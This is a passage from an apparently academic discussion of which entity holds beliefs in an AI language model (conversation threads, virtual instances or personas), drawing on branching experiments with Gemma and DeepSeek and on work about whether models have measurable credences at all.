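Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the believer. Chalmers rejects the model itself, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons: a model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. The hardware isn't a good candidate either, because one conversation may move between servers in different cities and one chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers settles on a thread,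 which lasts as long as the conversation. If the service switches to a different model halfway through, the new model takes over the text so far and the thread continues.

Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models partway through a conversation replaces one mind with another, if there are minds there at all. As a model processes a conversation, it stores lists of numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Only the model that computed these numbers can use them, so a new model has to process the whole conversation from the start and compute its own.

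They illustrate this with a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". By the same reasoning, a new model would receive the sentence "the package will probably arrive" but not the credence behind it. Moving the same model to another server would not cause this loss, because the model would recompute almost identical numbers.

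Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer what they call a virtual instance, a single model as it runs in a single conversation. For similar reasons, they reject the philosopher Jonathan Birch's more sceptical view that the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected to belong to one lasting mind.

### Branching a conversation

Smolin and Wilder tested how much beliefs differ between instances of one model. They gave Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 cases, such as a game of Werewolf, and had each model reason about each case five separate times without committing to a number. They then sampled several answers from each piece of reasoning when asking for the probability. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers for each model in each subject area.

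Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. The rest occurred among answers that started from exactly the same text.

This supports treating instances as having partly separate beliefs. But the figure covers only variation within a case, and instances may still agree on differences between cases, such as a high-risk patient and a low-risk one. Smolin and Wilder found evidence of such agreement when they used answers from one branch to predict answers from another. The predictions worked reasonably well, though usually less well than predictions within a branch, and sometimes much less well.

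Branching also helps when a single conversation contains too few choices to reveal a credence. Researchers can copy the conversation after the reasoning and put one question to each copy. Smolin and Wilder did this with all 16 questions. The inferred belief then belongs to the instance as it was just before the copies diverged.

The experiment doesn't settle the choice between Chalmers's threads and Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instances, because the same model wrote the reasoning and answered the questions. Researchers could give DeepSeek's reasoning to Gemma and ask it the same questions. If Gemma's answers clustered around the same values as DeepSeek's, most of the belief would have passed between the models through the text, as the thread view suggests it should. Answers that differed from DeepSeek's would favour Beckmann and Butlin's view.

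### Personas

An instance may also be too large a unit, because a user can sometimes make a model change character mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider personas, meaning stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a chatbot to be. The believer might be a persona within one conversation, or the same persona across all of a model's conversations. They think both views are serious rivals to the virtual instance and don't choose among the three.

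Researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model likes a task. In the default assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the same signal became strong for phishing. Other researchers found that a direction separating true claims from false ones also depended on the persona. A change of role may therefore alter the apparent belief as well as the preferences, so an observer can't assume that one stays fixed while she measures the other.

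Training experiments suggest that beliefs don't belong wholly to one role. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes ten models trained on immediate reactions that stemmed from a single core belief. Their choices also shifted towards that belief in roles the training hadn't used, but only 44% to 88% as much as in the trained roles. The shift in the other roles should have been close to zero if the belief belonged only to the trained roles, and just as large if it belonged entirely to the model. Roles may therefore share beliefs to some degree, as instances seem to.

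### Denying that there is a credence

Unstable choices don't by themselves show that a model has no credence to measure. The model in the package example has a definite credence of 0.6, yet it refuses a bet in one prompt and accepts it in the other. The case against a credence is stronger if the model's preferences are missing or circular within a single context, even after allowing for noise. A strict behaviourist then has no credence to attribute.

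Denying that AI models have beliefs at all would leave the successful predictions unexplained. Freedman and Toni can predict most of a model's choices between drugs, and Smolin and Wilder can predict a capable model's decisions about a patient from a single number. Freedman and Toni credit their models with only a weak kind of belief, tied to a narrow type of decision, because they haven't shown that this belief connects to a wider picture of the world.

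One can also deny that a model has credences on some questions while accepting that it has them on others. A model might have a credence that a patient has kidney disease, if its answers and decisions about that patient agree across framings, but have none on a question where every rewording produces a new answer. To find such cases, experimenters would have to let models decline to choose and record how often they do, before calculating a credence from the remaining answers.
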